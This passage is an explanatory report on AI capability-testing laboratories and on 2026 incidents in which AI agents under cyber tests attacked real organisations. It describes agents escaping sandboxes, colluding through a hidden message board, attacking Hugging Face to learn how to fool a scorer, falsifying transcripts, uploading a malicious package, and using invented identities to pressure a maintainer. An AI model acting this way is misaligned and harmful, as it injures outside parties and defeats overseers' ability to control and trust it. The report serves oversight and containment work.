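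UK AISI and RAND Europe, a research institute, are developing indicators of how much energy and water companies rely on AI, where that makes them fragile and how well they could recover from a failure. A utility might score badly because it depends on a single supplier or because its staff have lost the skills to work without AI. The project also covers food and telecommunications in less detail. RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK's critical national infrastructure* does not include tests of whether a model can attack a plant.

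The US Department of Energy's Mjölnir test bed, developed with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, tests how well AI models resist attack. Energy companies and researchers upload a model and try to manipulate it or extract sensitive data, according to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*. A model that does well on this test could still be very good at attacking a power station.

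The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, is planning something closer to an attack test. It is developing cyber-risk benchmarks for critical national infrastructure, with standard tasks and measures for comparing AI agents. A linked research laboratory will build and evaluate agents for attack and defence. Greenberg describes the plans in *Turing Institute Develops AI Cyber Tools to Defend Critical National Infrastructure* but reports no results. For now, Britain's main public evidence on AI attacks against industrial control systems is "Cooling Tower", where the best published result is three successes in ten attempts.

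## Does each field need its own laboratory?

The institute that built "Cooling Tower" also tests models' chemical and biological abilities, so one organisation can cover several fields. SecureBio and Irregular each concentrate on one field, and both arrangements have produced useful results. Separate laboratories are worth the extra cost only if work in one field would otherwise hinder work in another. The fields do differ in how quickly testers get an answer, which experts they need, what can go wrong during a test and where it must take place.

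### Waiting for a result

A computer can check a captured flag within seconds. A biological result can take weeks, and may still rest on a proxy task.

| Test | Time to a result | What could make the result misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag exercise | Seconds after the model submits a flag | The model may have cheated |
| Cyber range | Median of 15 to 43 hours per attempt on Zero Energy, depending on the model | Nobody defends the network |
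| Biology questions with fixed answers | Seconds after the model answers | The answer key may be wrong |
| Wet-lab trial | Eight weeks at the bench for Active Site, then six months to publication | The harmless proxy may need different skills |
| Attack on industrial test equipment | Minutes to hours | The change may be too brief to do damage |

Quick feedback makes a laboratory's mistakes easier to correct. A cyber team that finds a fault in a task can often fix it and run the task again the same day. When Active Site's staff supplied too little DNA for the virus task, repeating it would have meant bringing people back to the laboratory.

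Feedback also affects how much computing a test needs. The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that extra computing helps an agent most when the agent can check its own work, for example by trying an exploit, and does little where feedback is weak or absent. On HealthBench, a set of healthcare tasks, every model stopped improving within its usual computing budget. A laboratory that used its cyber computing budget in every field could waste a good deal of money.

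These differences don't match the divisions between fields, though. A program marks the DNA-design task in ABC-Bench, whereas AISI's cyber experts graded malicious code by hand. Slow feedback justifies planning a wet-lab trial separately from a week of computer tests, but it does little to justify giving the two jobs to different organisations.

### Experts, hazards and buildings

Expertise is harder to share, because judging whether an exploit would work on a company's network takes different training from working out why a cell culture died. Ghanem said that even within cyber, building tests with Windows machines takes skills that the makers of capture-the-flag exercises don't necessarily use.

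However, many people in a specialist laboratory have skills that any field could use. Mueller and Donoughe list the professions on SecureBio's AI team as virology, machine learning, software engineering and policy. A cyber laboratory could use all of these except virology. UK AISI employs weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers in one organisation, according to The New York Times.

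techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) makes the case for separation. techUK, a trade association for technology companies, welcomed Britain's plan for an AI Biosecurity Lab because the field has very specific risks and needs specialised technical talent. That explains why the country needs biosecurity specialists, but not why they need a different employer from the cyber specialists.

The new laboratory may not test AI models. The government will spend £100 million on it and says the laboratory will use AI to detect and track biological threats, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The same package gives UK AISI another £120 million. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that details of the laboratory's remit have yet to emerge. Its creation therefore isn't evidence that Britain has decided to split up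 its model testing.

Cyber and biological tests can also have conflicting requirements for internet access. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes controlled internet access as critical to some realistic cyber tests, because real attackers use the internet. Biological testers need to keep their questions and the models' answers away from any such connection. If both teams used the same machines, a model that escaped a cyber sandbox might find the biological answer keys.

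A wet-lab trial also brings duties that a hacking team doesn't normally have, such as laboratory safety training and biosafety review. One institute could run both kinds of testing with separate computer networks and safety officers, but a laboratory with a dozen staff might reasonably take on only one kind of hazard.

The fields can't share much physical space either. A cyber range needs powerful servers, Active Site's trial needed a biosafety level 2 laboratory, and a plant test may need spare controllers to replace any that break. But testers can borrow a facility, as Anthropic did when it worked with PNNL's model water plant. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly proposes adapting existing cyber ranges for a planned platform to test defensive uses of AI, and building new ones only for sectors that have none.

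### What the fields have in common

Laboratories in every field have to draw out a model's full ability, decide how many attempts are enough and work out what an agent did. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has a team that studies these problems across fields. According to the institute's *Science of Evaluations*, the team's projects include a protocol for elicitation experiments, a way to check automated graders and methods for analysing transcripts. The team has also released HiBayES, a statistical method similar to the Bayesian analysis that Hong and colleagues used to pool the results of their wet-lab tasks.

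AISI's work on computing budgets shows how one institute can apply a finding from one field to others. After its cyber tests with Irregular showed that larger budgets mattered, AISI's methods team tried them on software engineering, mathematics, academic questions and healthcare. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. A laboratory that tested only hacking would have had less reason to make this wider comparison, which also showed that healthcare was an exception.

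Fields can share much of their software too. AISI gives away its Inspect program, which runs models on test tasks and scores them. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, encouraged applicants for its 2025 evaluation grants to build tests that work with Inspect. Those grants were typically worth $200,000 to $5 million, and a small specialist group that had to write its own software could spend much of such a grant on it.

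But shared software didn't cover everything AISI's cyber team needed. Ghanem said Inspect's ready-made options mostly suited simple networks of containers, which are lightweight, isolated software environments. AISI considered extending them but would still have struggled to include Windows machines or realistic monitoring, so it put its ranges on dedicated servers.

Access to models may be the best reason for fields to work together. Testers often share a single connection to a pre-release model and quickly reach its usage limit, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Biology and cyber teams in the same institute can agree on who goes first, whereas separate laboratories may not know they are competing for the same connection. Open Philanthropy also expected tighter security requirements to make access harder for outside evaluators, and each small laboratory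 would have to meet those requirements on its own.

The table sorts the work by how much of it fields can share.

| Part of the work | Can fields share it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Threat models, tasks and expert marking | No | Only someone who knows the field can tell a realistic task from a poor imitation |
| Benches, ranges and model plants | Rarely | Each suits one kind of test, though outsiders can borrow it |
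| Safety rules during a test | Partly | Staff can share incident procedures, but a leaked question and a burst pipe need different precautions |
| Elicitation | Mostly | The methods carry over, but the right computing budget depends on the task |
| Software for running agents | Mostly | Complex ranges and laboratory robots need additions of their own |
| Statistics | Yes | Ten attempts give a wide interval in any field |
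| Agreements with developers, and secure storage of models | Yes | One negotiation and one secure system can serve several teams |

### Arrangements between the two

UK AISI keeps the shared work in one place and brings in outside specialists when it needs them. It works with companies such as SpecterOps and Irregular, and its official partners include the National Cyber Security Centre, the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, Dstl, according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*.

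The American centre depends even more on other agencies. Its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow tests in classified environments, and government experts can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). The centre can therefore borrow a weapons scientist who already has a security clearance instead of hiring one and waiting for approval. But these experts work for other agencies, which may need them at the same time.

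The European Union has tried another arrangement, in which one public office buys tests from several groups. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a notice inviting bids for technical help with the law of that name, describes six lots, or separate contracts. Five cover particular risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of control over AI
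- harmful manipulation
- wider social harms

The sixth lot pays for software, cloud support and methods for testing agents across different risks. The Commission therefore decided that the fields needed different experts but could use some of the same tools.

A consortium led by FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, won the CBRN lot. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) describes how the work is divided over the three-year contract. FAR.AI brings experience of attacking models' safeguards, SecureBio assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, another nonprofit, models risk. Of the three subcontractors, GovAI works on threat models, Nemesys Insights covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Equistamp engineers the tests.

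For its share of the work, SecureBio will fit ready-made tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test into the Commission's system, write new ones to fill gaps, compare models with human experts, and build software that makes biological testing more consistent (SecureBio, 2026). This suits a small specialist, because FAR.AI leads the consortium and SecureBio can concentrate on biology. FAR.AI's skills are less tied to one field, and it is also a subcontractor on the manipulation lot.

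The design has some weaknesses. The notice lists similar tasks for all five risk lots, including a reference procedure and a reporting template. Without coordination, the Commission could end up with five templates and no easy way to compare results across lots. The CBRN lot also combines fields that need quite different experts, such as virology and reactor fuel. Critical infrastructure has no lot of its own.

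The Commission plans to support a new European evaluation capacity in 2027, which must include cybersecurity and could also give early warning of risks in biotechnology. Most leading third-party evaluators are based outside the EU, according to the Commission's action plan. Starting with cyber seems sensible because Europe already has many security specialists. To test biological risks as well, the new body will need its own biologists or a partner such as SecureBio.

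### People and money

UK AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. It also has priority access to a national computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion, which it shares with other researchers. Most specialist laboratories have far less money, and much of it pays for single projects.

The European figures in the table come from SamuelK's *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (2025), and the figure for Irregular comes from SiliconANGLE's *Irregular raises $80M to set AI security standards for frontier models* (2025).

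| Organisation or project | Money | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £66 million a year, before the extra £120 million | Several fields, safeguards and research |
| US centre (CAISSI) | About $10 million in fiscal 2026 | Cyber, chemical and biological tests, among other work |
| EU cyber lot | €2 million | Cyberattack risks |
| EU CBRN lot | €1.8 million | Four kinds of weapon, over three years |
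| EU agent-testing lot | €1.08 million | Software and cloud support for several fields |
| Irregular | $80 million from investors in 2025 | Testing systems and defensive products |
| Active Site's trial | $1.9 million | One wet-lab trial with 153 people |

The EU's CBRN lot is worth €600,000 a year. Over its three years, that would pay for roughly one trial like Active Site's, with almost nothing left for the workshops, computer tests and briefings the contract also requires. The consortium can therefore do a good deal of testing on computers, but a large wet-lab trial would need other funding.

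American officials want the US centre to grow. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) sets out a request to raise its funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, partly for cyber, chemical and biological testing. A bill in Congress would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That would be slightly more than UK AISI's current annual budget.

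Governments struggle to match private pay in every field. The New York Times reported that UK AISI pays staff below its senior leadership up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year, and that many have turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Some described the job as a government "tour of duty". Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, used the same phrase at a hearing in July about recruiting testers. Short stays make shared software and written procedures more valuable, because they let new testers continue work that would otherwise be lost when a colleague leaves.

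Computing still costs less than people for many cyber tests. When AISI allowed 50 million tokens, it spent an average of about $10 per attempt, and always less than $60. Ten attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost about $7,000, less than half a month's pay for one of AISI's best-paid testers.

Longer tasks could change that. AISI estimates that a task that would take a person a week can require billions of tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $85 per 100 million tokens on "The Last Ones", and at that rate an attempt using 1 billion tokens would cost $850. Ten attempts at each of 70 such tasks would cost almost $600,000 per model. A laboratory with a budget like the EU's cyber lot could afford to do that only a few times.

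Some costs are specific to one field. A client asked Equistamp for a harder version of a well-known hacking test, in which models would have to exploit serious flaws that nobody has published. Equistamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that the Russian and North Korean governments also bid for them. Biology and infrastructure laboratories have no equivalent expense, but they must pay for chemicals, safety staff and damaged equipment.

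### Testing in 48 to 72 hours

Laboratories can't always use the staff and computers they have, because developers give them so little time. Before a release, Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations or more in about 48 to 72 hours. It tests the new model and at least one other for comparison, and varies the settings to cover different threats. Some testers told Axios in July that they now get days instead of weeks.

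A short deadline leaves little time to read what the models did. Suppose a laboratory runs 3,000 simulations and a person needs ten minutes to read each transcript. Reading them all would take 500 hours, or about three eight-hour days for 21 people. Some of Irregular's simulations last hundreds of turns, so ten minutes is probably too low.

Irregular says manual review is necessary but can't keep up with this amount of data. Automatic monitoring doesn't solve the problem either, because most tools flag the attacks the model is supposed to carry out. Irregular also wants to recheck each test environment before every run, which takes more of the same three days.

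Deadlines also reduce the number of attempts. A tester with 72 hours couldn't run two typical GPT-6 Astra attempts on Zero Energy back to back. Running ten within that time would need ten simultaneous copies of the range and a connection to the model that could support them all. If a laboratory ran only three attempts and the model failed them all, the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate would still reach 56%, compared with 28% after ten failures.

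Short testing periods limit some fields more than others. Cyber teams can automate most of their work, and biology teams can run question sets in a few days, but SecureBio's expert conversations are harder to speed up, and a wet-lab trial would take too long. A developer that allows 72 hours will therefore learn most about the abilities that are easiest to test automatically, even if the greater danger is in another field.

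Combining laboratories wouldn't give them more time with a model, but it could reduce the time they spend setting up access and software. Specialists can also prepare tasks, answer keys and equipment before a model arrives. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of the testing company Apollo Research, has argued that outsiders should test models during training instead of just before release. His main concern is that a misaligned model could do harm inside the company before it is released, but earlier access would also give slow tests more time to finish.

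AISI is trying to use shorter runs, which need less computing power, to predict how models would perform with large computing budgets. A reliable method would help most with cyber and software tasks, but it would not shorten wet-lab trials.

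## How did cyber tests reach real organisations in 2026?

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and UK AISI all disclosed that models in cyber tests had acted against real organisations. A laboratory that runs thousands of simulations in three days and can't read most of the transcripts may not notice that a model has attacked the wrong target. In the disclosed cases, the models reached the internet in three ways.

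| Where the test ran | How the models reached the internet | When they acted | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own systems | They broke out of an isolated environment | July 2026, after earlier breaches during training | Hugging Face, the main victim |
| Environments built by Irregular | A connection was open by mistake | From January 2026 | Anthropic, while searching old transcripts in July |
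| UK AISI's research systems | AISI had allowed it | 25–28 July 2026 | AISI's security team, on 28 July |

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each task specifies a flaw in a program that the model has to use to capture a flag. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but agents could install software from Artifactory, an internal OpenAI package store that had internet access.

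The trouble had started during training in May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began leaving notes for one another in the package store and found a way to make the store contact the internet for them. One team at OpenAI saw some of this in late May. In early July the agents' heavy use knocked the store out of service, but the managers who handled the outage didn't know about the notes or why they mattered. Staff rebuilt the store, which happened to wipe the notes, and OpenAI restarted its cyber tests. By 8 July the agents had got back onto the internet and started a new message board.

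An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of what followed. On 10 July one agent found exposed login credentials on the public internet for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Over the next three days, agents used these credentials and previously unknown software flaws to run commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and take a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut the agents out on 13 July and announced it on 16 July, before anyone had traced it to OpenAI.

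OpenAI took longer to notice the attack. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that on 17 July the company contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether its data was safe. Two days later, an alert about unusual use of credentials led OpenAI's security team to the company's own agents. By then the agents had also gained administrator control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers. The company publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July, and later acknowledged that some earlier signs could have prompted a faster response.

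### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI (2026) first described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the test, but outside investigators found a different main motive. OpenAI invited two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to work at its offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

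About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag (the answer) for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would check their transcripts to see whether they had used the intended flaw. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check transcripts, so the agents could have passed without the attack by submitting the flags they had generated.

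Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside the task, but joined anyway. OpenAI describes one agent that noted it had no authority to harm real infrastructure and paused. Another agent then set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. OpenAI trains some models to work in teams, and thinks this training may have taught agents to look for partners even where the company had given them no way to communicate.

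The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small and obvious tests of the technique. The agents' reasoning showed that they were trying to deceive the scorer, and METR saw no attempts to deceive people. Even so, a laboratory that relies on transcripts to reconstruct an incident can no longer assume they are accurate.

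OpenAI set the dates that METR's investigation covered, and the agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether the agents had hacked anyone else. The investigators couldn't question the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. The transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. It once failed to make clear that an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. METR noticed no deliberate lies in the model's analysis but wasn't confident that it would have caught them.

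METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 of free computing for the analysis. It said it had considered that its report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. The number of agents and messages is probably more reliable than the explanation of the agents' motives, which depends on the agents' written reasoning, read mostly by another AI system.

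### The open connection at Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber tests the same day. By 24 July it had found six runs, making up three incidents, in which Claude had broken into real organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All six runs used environments built by Irregular.

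The prompts given to Claude described its environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding between the two companies. Unlike OpenAI's agents, then, Claude didn't have to get past any barrier. It also used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords.

In the first incident, Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack a fictional company whose name matched a real website. In four runs it had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company and broke in. It took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows. In all four runs the model recognised at some point that the company was real but continued. Anthropic reported in a later assessment, published on 9 September, that the model also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, details that were not in the July account.

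Claude Mythos 5 caused the second incident by uploading a malicious package to PyPI, the public store that supplies most Python software. It needed an email address to open an account, and getting one at first appeared to require a phone number, so it tried to find money to pay for one. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's network.

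The third model, an internal research model, scanned about 9,000 possible targets when it couldn't reach the fictional one. It broke into one company's application and stopped after concluding that the company had no connection with the exercise.

The first review had missed some transcripts. In August, while collecting material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that the model then tried eight times to leave the task but had no working way to do so. It went on to find someone else's machine, gain administrator access and view one person's private information.

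Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cyber. A first scan picked out 9.2 million (just under 2%) with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. Claude found the same four incidents, and no others as serious. This is reassuring about the scale of the problem, but it depends on one Claude model's ability to recognise misconduct by others.

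Other developers had used the same environments. On 29 July Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also broken into a real website with the same name as a fictional target. Meta disclosed a similar breach on 5 August. *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* (Griffin and Metz) identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reports that Meta also learned of the incident from Irregular.

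Google's case was the last to become public. Gemini entered three websites in May, once by guessing a password and twice by using credentials it found in public, according to Reuters' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Google said Gemini had treated the sites as within the test's scope, and that it stopped hacking in all three cases.

### Permitted internet access at UK AISI

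In July, AISI ran seven models through a total of 122 attempts on two cyber ranges to compare an existing range with a new one. It deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber filters.

In 10 of the 122 runs, AISI found 19 separate unsanctioned actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Most belonged to one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent researched the project's volunteer maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

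The agent also tried to get real people, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code by sending them messages and files. AISI has found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases only an alert human had prevented it.

Nine of the 10 runs came from Mythos 5's 43 attempts, and one came from GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. Mythos 5 may well be more prone to this conduct, but the runs weren't independent, so the usual statistics would overstate the evidence. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with accounts for them to reuse, and later agents found them. In the GPT-5.6 Sol run, the model picked up an access token that another developer's agent had left in public, according to OpenAI (2026).

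The conduct began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team was watching AISI's systems in general, but nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself. AISI had ended the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert.

### Why the tests went wrong

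Only some of the incidents at Irregular happened because a fictional name matched that of a real website. Irregular says it normally checks whether a fictional name is in use, but this website was little known and the check missed it. The attacks by Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's models involved this kind of accidental match, but Mythos 5's upload to PyPI and the research model's scan of 9,000 targets did not.

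Unclear scope played a larger part. None of Anthropic's prompts in the four incidents stated which systems Claude could attack. Irregular says the instructions in the scenario with the shared name gave the internal addresses where the model should find its target. Both accounts can be true, because telling a model where to find a target doesn't forbid it to look elsewhere. In July, Anthropic thought a prompt with a clear scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

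The other two cases give less reason for confidence. According to OpenAI, AISI's prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not. It didn't specify what they could do with their internet access, and AISI hadn't thought it necessary to rule out deceiving strangers. ExploitGym's instructions were stricter. They told agents to use one particular flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. The agents discussed that rule at length and put a great deal of effort into getting round it.

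Many of the models faced tasks that they couldn't complete or that seemed impossible. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. Those 198 tasks, 22% of the total, made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. METR explains that the benchmark's makers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks, in which the named flaw could not be used in the way the task required.

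Impossible tasks are strongly linked to misconduct, but they don't fully explain it. Agents with hard tasks also work for longer, and OpenAI found that the agents behind the attack had used unusually large amounts of computing power. They had more time to find the message board as well as more reason to use it. At AISI, faulty prompts led some agents to conclude that no permitted solution existed, but others had all the instructions they needed and still went outside the scope.

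The January incident with Opus 4.6 is the clearest case of a task that the model had no way to end. The model had made its own target unreachable and tried eight times to stop. If the test had accepted one of those attempts, the run would have ended before it reached anyone else's machine.

No laboratory or developer was monitoring these tests closely enough to stop a model as it acted. Ordinary security tools were little help because they also flag the permitted attacks. Irregular says its incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns.

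Incidents this rare are easy to miss but still dangerous. If the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, a laboratory that ran 30,000 simulations could expect about three incidents and would have a 95% chance of at least one. A reviewer who read 100 of the transcripts at random would have only about a 1% chance of finding any of the three. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. AISI found its incident within three days, partly because one agent sent data in a conspicuous way.

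### Anthropic's two explanations

In July Anthropic judged its three incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and test environment. Anthropic argued that Claude had followed its instructions. It had told Claude to attack a target and said that everything Claude could reach was simulated, so when Claude reached real systems, it treated them as part of the exercise. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model, its newest, had stopped when it identified its target as real.

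The September assessment was harsher. Anthropic now identified two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic said it had relied too heavily on what Claude had written about its own beliefs.

Mythos 5 gave the most detailed reasons for thinking it was in a simulation. Early in its run, it noted that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet was real. It then decided that the internet was fake, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. It never reconsidered, and treated the real systems that installed its package as participants in the exercise.

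Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 attacked only because it thought the internet was simulated. If so, stronger signs that the internet was real should have stopped it. Researchers used resampling, which means restarting the model from a point in the original transcript, and changed the evidence it saw to find out whether it would act differently. Stronger signs of a real internet made the model more likely to mention possible harm but had little effect on what it did. It stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous.

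Other tests supported the same conclusion. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of output from the incident, without the earlier transcript, the copies were much more likely to recognise that a system was real than the model had been during the attack. When questioned afterwards, Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more readily if Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the answer. Researchers also examined the model's internal activity, but found only weak evidence that its statements differed from its internal state.

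Resampling also made the good news from July less convincing. The research model had stopped in the original run but continued the attack in most of the reruns, and Anthropic now thinks the original outcome may have been luck. Google's three cases in which Gemini stopped may have a better explanation than luck, but three cases are too few to show that the model would stop reliably.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed, almost without question, that it was a permitted target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so a clear scope might have prevented this incident. Anthropic hasn't studied the Opus 4.6 incident as closely, but considers it less worrying because the model had tried to leave.

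The company then built simulated versions of the incidents to compare its models. In one, a capture-the-flag task with no solution within the stated scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in about 30%. These figures are hard to apply to real systems because the newer models always wrote that the environment was simulated, which was true this time, before they did anything harmful.

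Anthropic couldn't find a single cause in Mythos 5's training. Biased reasoning had become less common across Anthropic's released models over time, and adding more alignment training reduced it further. But the company's tests before release had not shown that Mythos 5 might behave this way. They had never included a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real.

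The September explanation is better supported because it rests on experiments that varied the evidence and measured what the models did. The July explanation still matters because all four incidents needed an open connection, and Anthropic still believes that none would have happened if the environments had been sealed. The misconfiguration explains how the models reached real organisations, and the misalignment explains much of what at least Mythos 5 did there. Anthropic found no evidence that Claude, unlike the models in the Hugging Face attack, tried to hide its actions or coordinate with other agents. This finding doesn't cover AISI's test, in which Mythos 5 created false identities and edited its earlier activity. Anthropic plans to assess the transcripts from that test separately.

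### Who disclosed what, and when

Irregular learned of the problem from Anthropic on 27 July and informed the other affected developers within days. Google did not publicly confirm its incidents until 18 September, seven weeks after Anthropic's first disclosure. Irregular waited to publish its own account until the developers had spoken, which it said was out of respect for their processes.

Google made sure that the three organisations knew about the breaches, but it didn't disclose them publicly until after The Wall Street Journal had reported them. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) says that Google saw no need for an announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended. That is a weak reason for not announcing the breaches, since they harmed outside organisations and other laboratories could have learned from the mistake.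 Hamit's *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (2026) says that Meta's statement named neither its model nor the organisation the model had attacked.

Irregular attributes the incidents to a single test scenario and treats the later disclosures as the same underlying issue, but Anthropic's July post describes a different fictional scenario for each of its three incidents. An open connection could link them all, but Irregular explains only the shared name in any detail and says little about the PyPI upload or the wide scan for targets.

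The company also argued that the incident showed nothing notable about any model's abilities or behaviour, because the website was so easy to break into. That is a fair point about ability, but it is harder to accept about behaviour, given what Anthropic's resampling later showed about Mythos 5.

OpenAI's August report disclosed more about the company's detection failures, but Forlini notes that it omitted the exact prompt its researchers gave the agents. METR described the instructions in general terms, but without the exact wording, outsiders can't check how clearly the prompt set the scope or repeat the test.

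METR (2026) also did an initial scan of its own tests. It found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties, and promised a fuller update.

METR's investigation of the Claude incidents has broader terms than the six days at OpenAI. The first agreement ran for eight weeks and could be extended, according to Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. METR can examine transcripts from before and after the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its conclusions about incidents without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

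METR has since published two other pieces of work on Anthropic, but neither reports the results of that investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the company's internal risk report for August. The review was done under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication, though the company made no redactions. A longer METR report in November examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research and was separate from the hacking investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR does not appear to have published its findings on the four incidents by early December, so most of the evidence about why Claude attacked real organisations still comes from Anthropic.

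## How should a test be contained without losing realism?

Laboratories had to change how they run tests before the attacks were fully explained. Between August and November 2026, a developer, a laboratory and several government agencies each published measures for containing models under test. The first was Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in which the company asks every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a list of practices. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), UK AISI describes changes to its own tests.

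In mid-October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, followed in November with *Securing AI testing environments* (2026).

Anthropic admitted that its earlier tests had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The new measures add more layers, so one mistake is less likely to expose a real organisation. If a laboratory wanted to test whether a pre-release model with its cyber filters switched off could steal a file from a simulated freight company, it would need controls at every stage, from planning the test to restarting it after a problem.

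### Sealing the environment

The laboratory first works out how the test could go wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) recommends studying how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. This threat model differs from the one behind the test itself because the AI is now the possible attacker and the victims could be people unconnected with the test. Irregular points out that most security products protect an organisation from outsiders, and sometimes from its own staff, but few protect people outside the organisation from an automated insider that can hack.

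By default, Anthropic wants cyber tests to run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The model usually runs on the developer's computers, and the sandbox holds the tools it uses. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that when a model writes code or issues a command, test software runs it inside the sandbox. The sandbox therefore needs one outside connection, to the interface it uses to exchange messages with the model.

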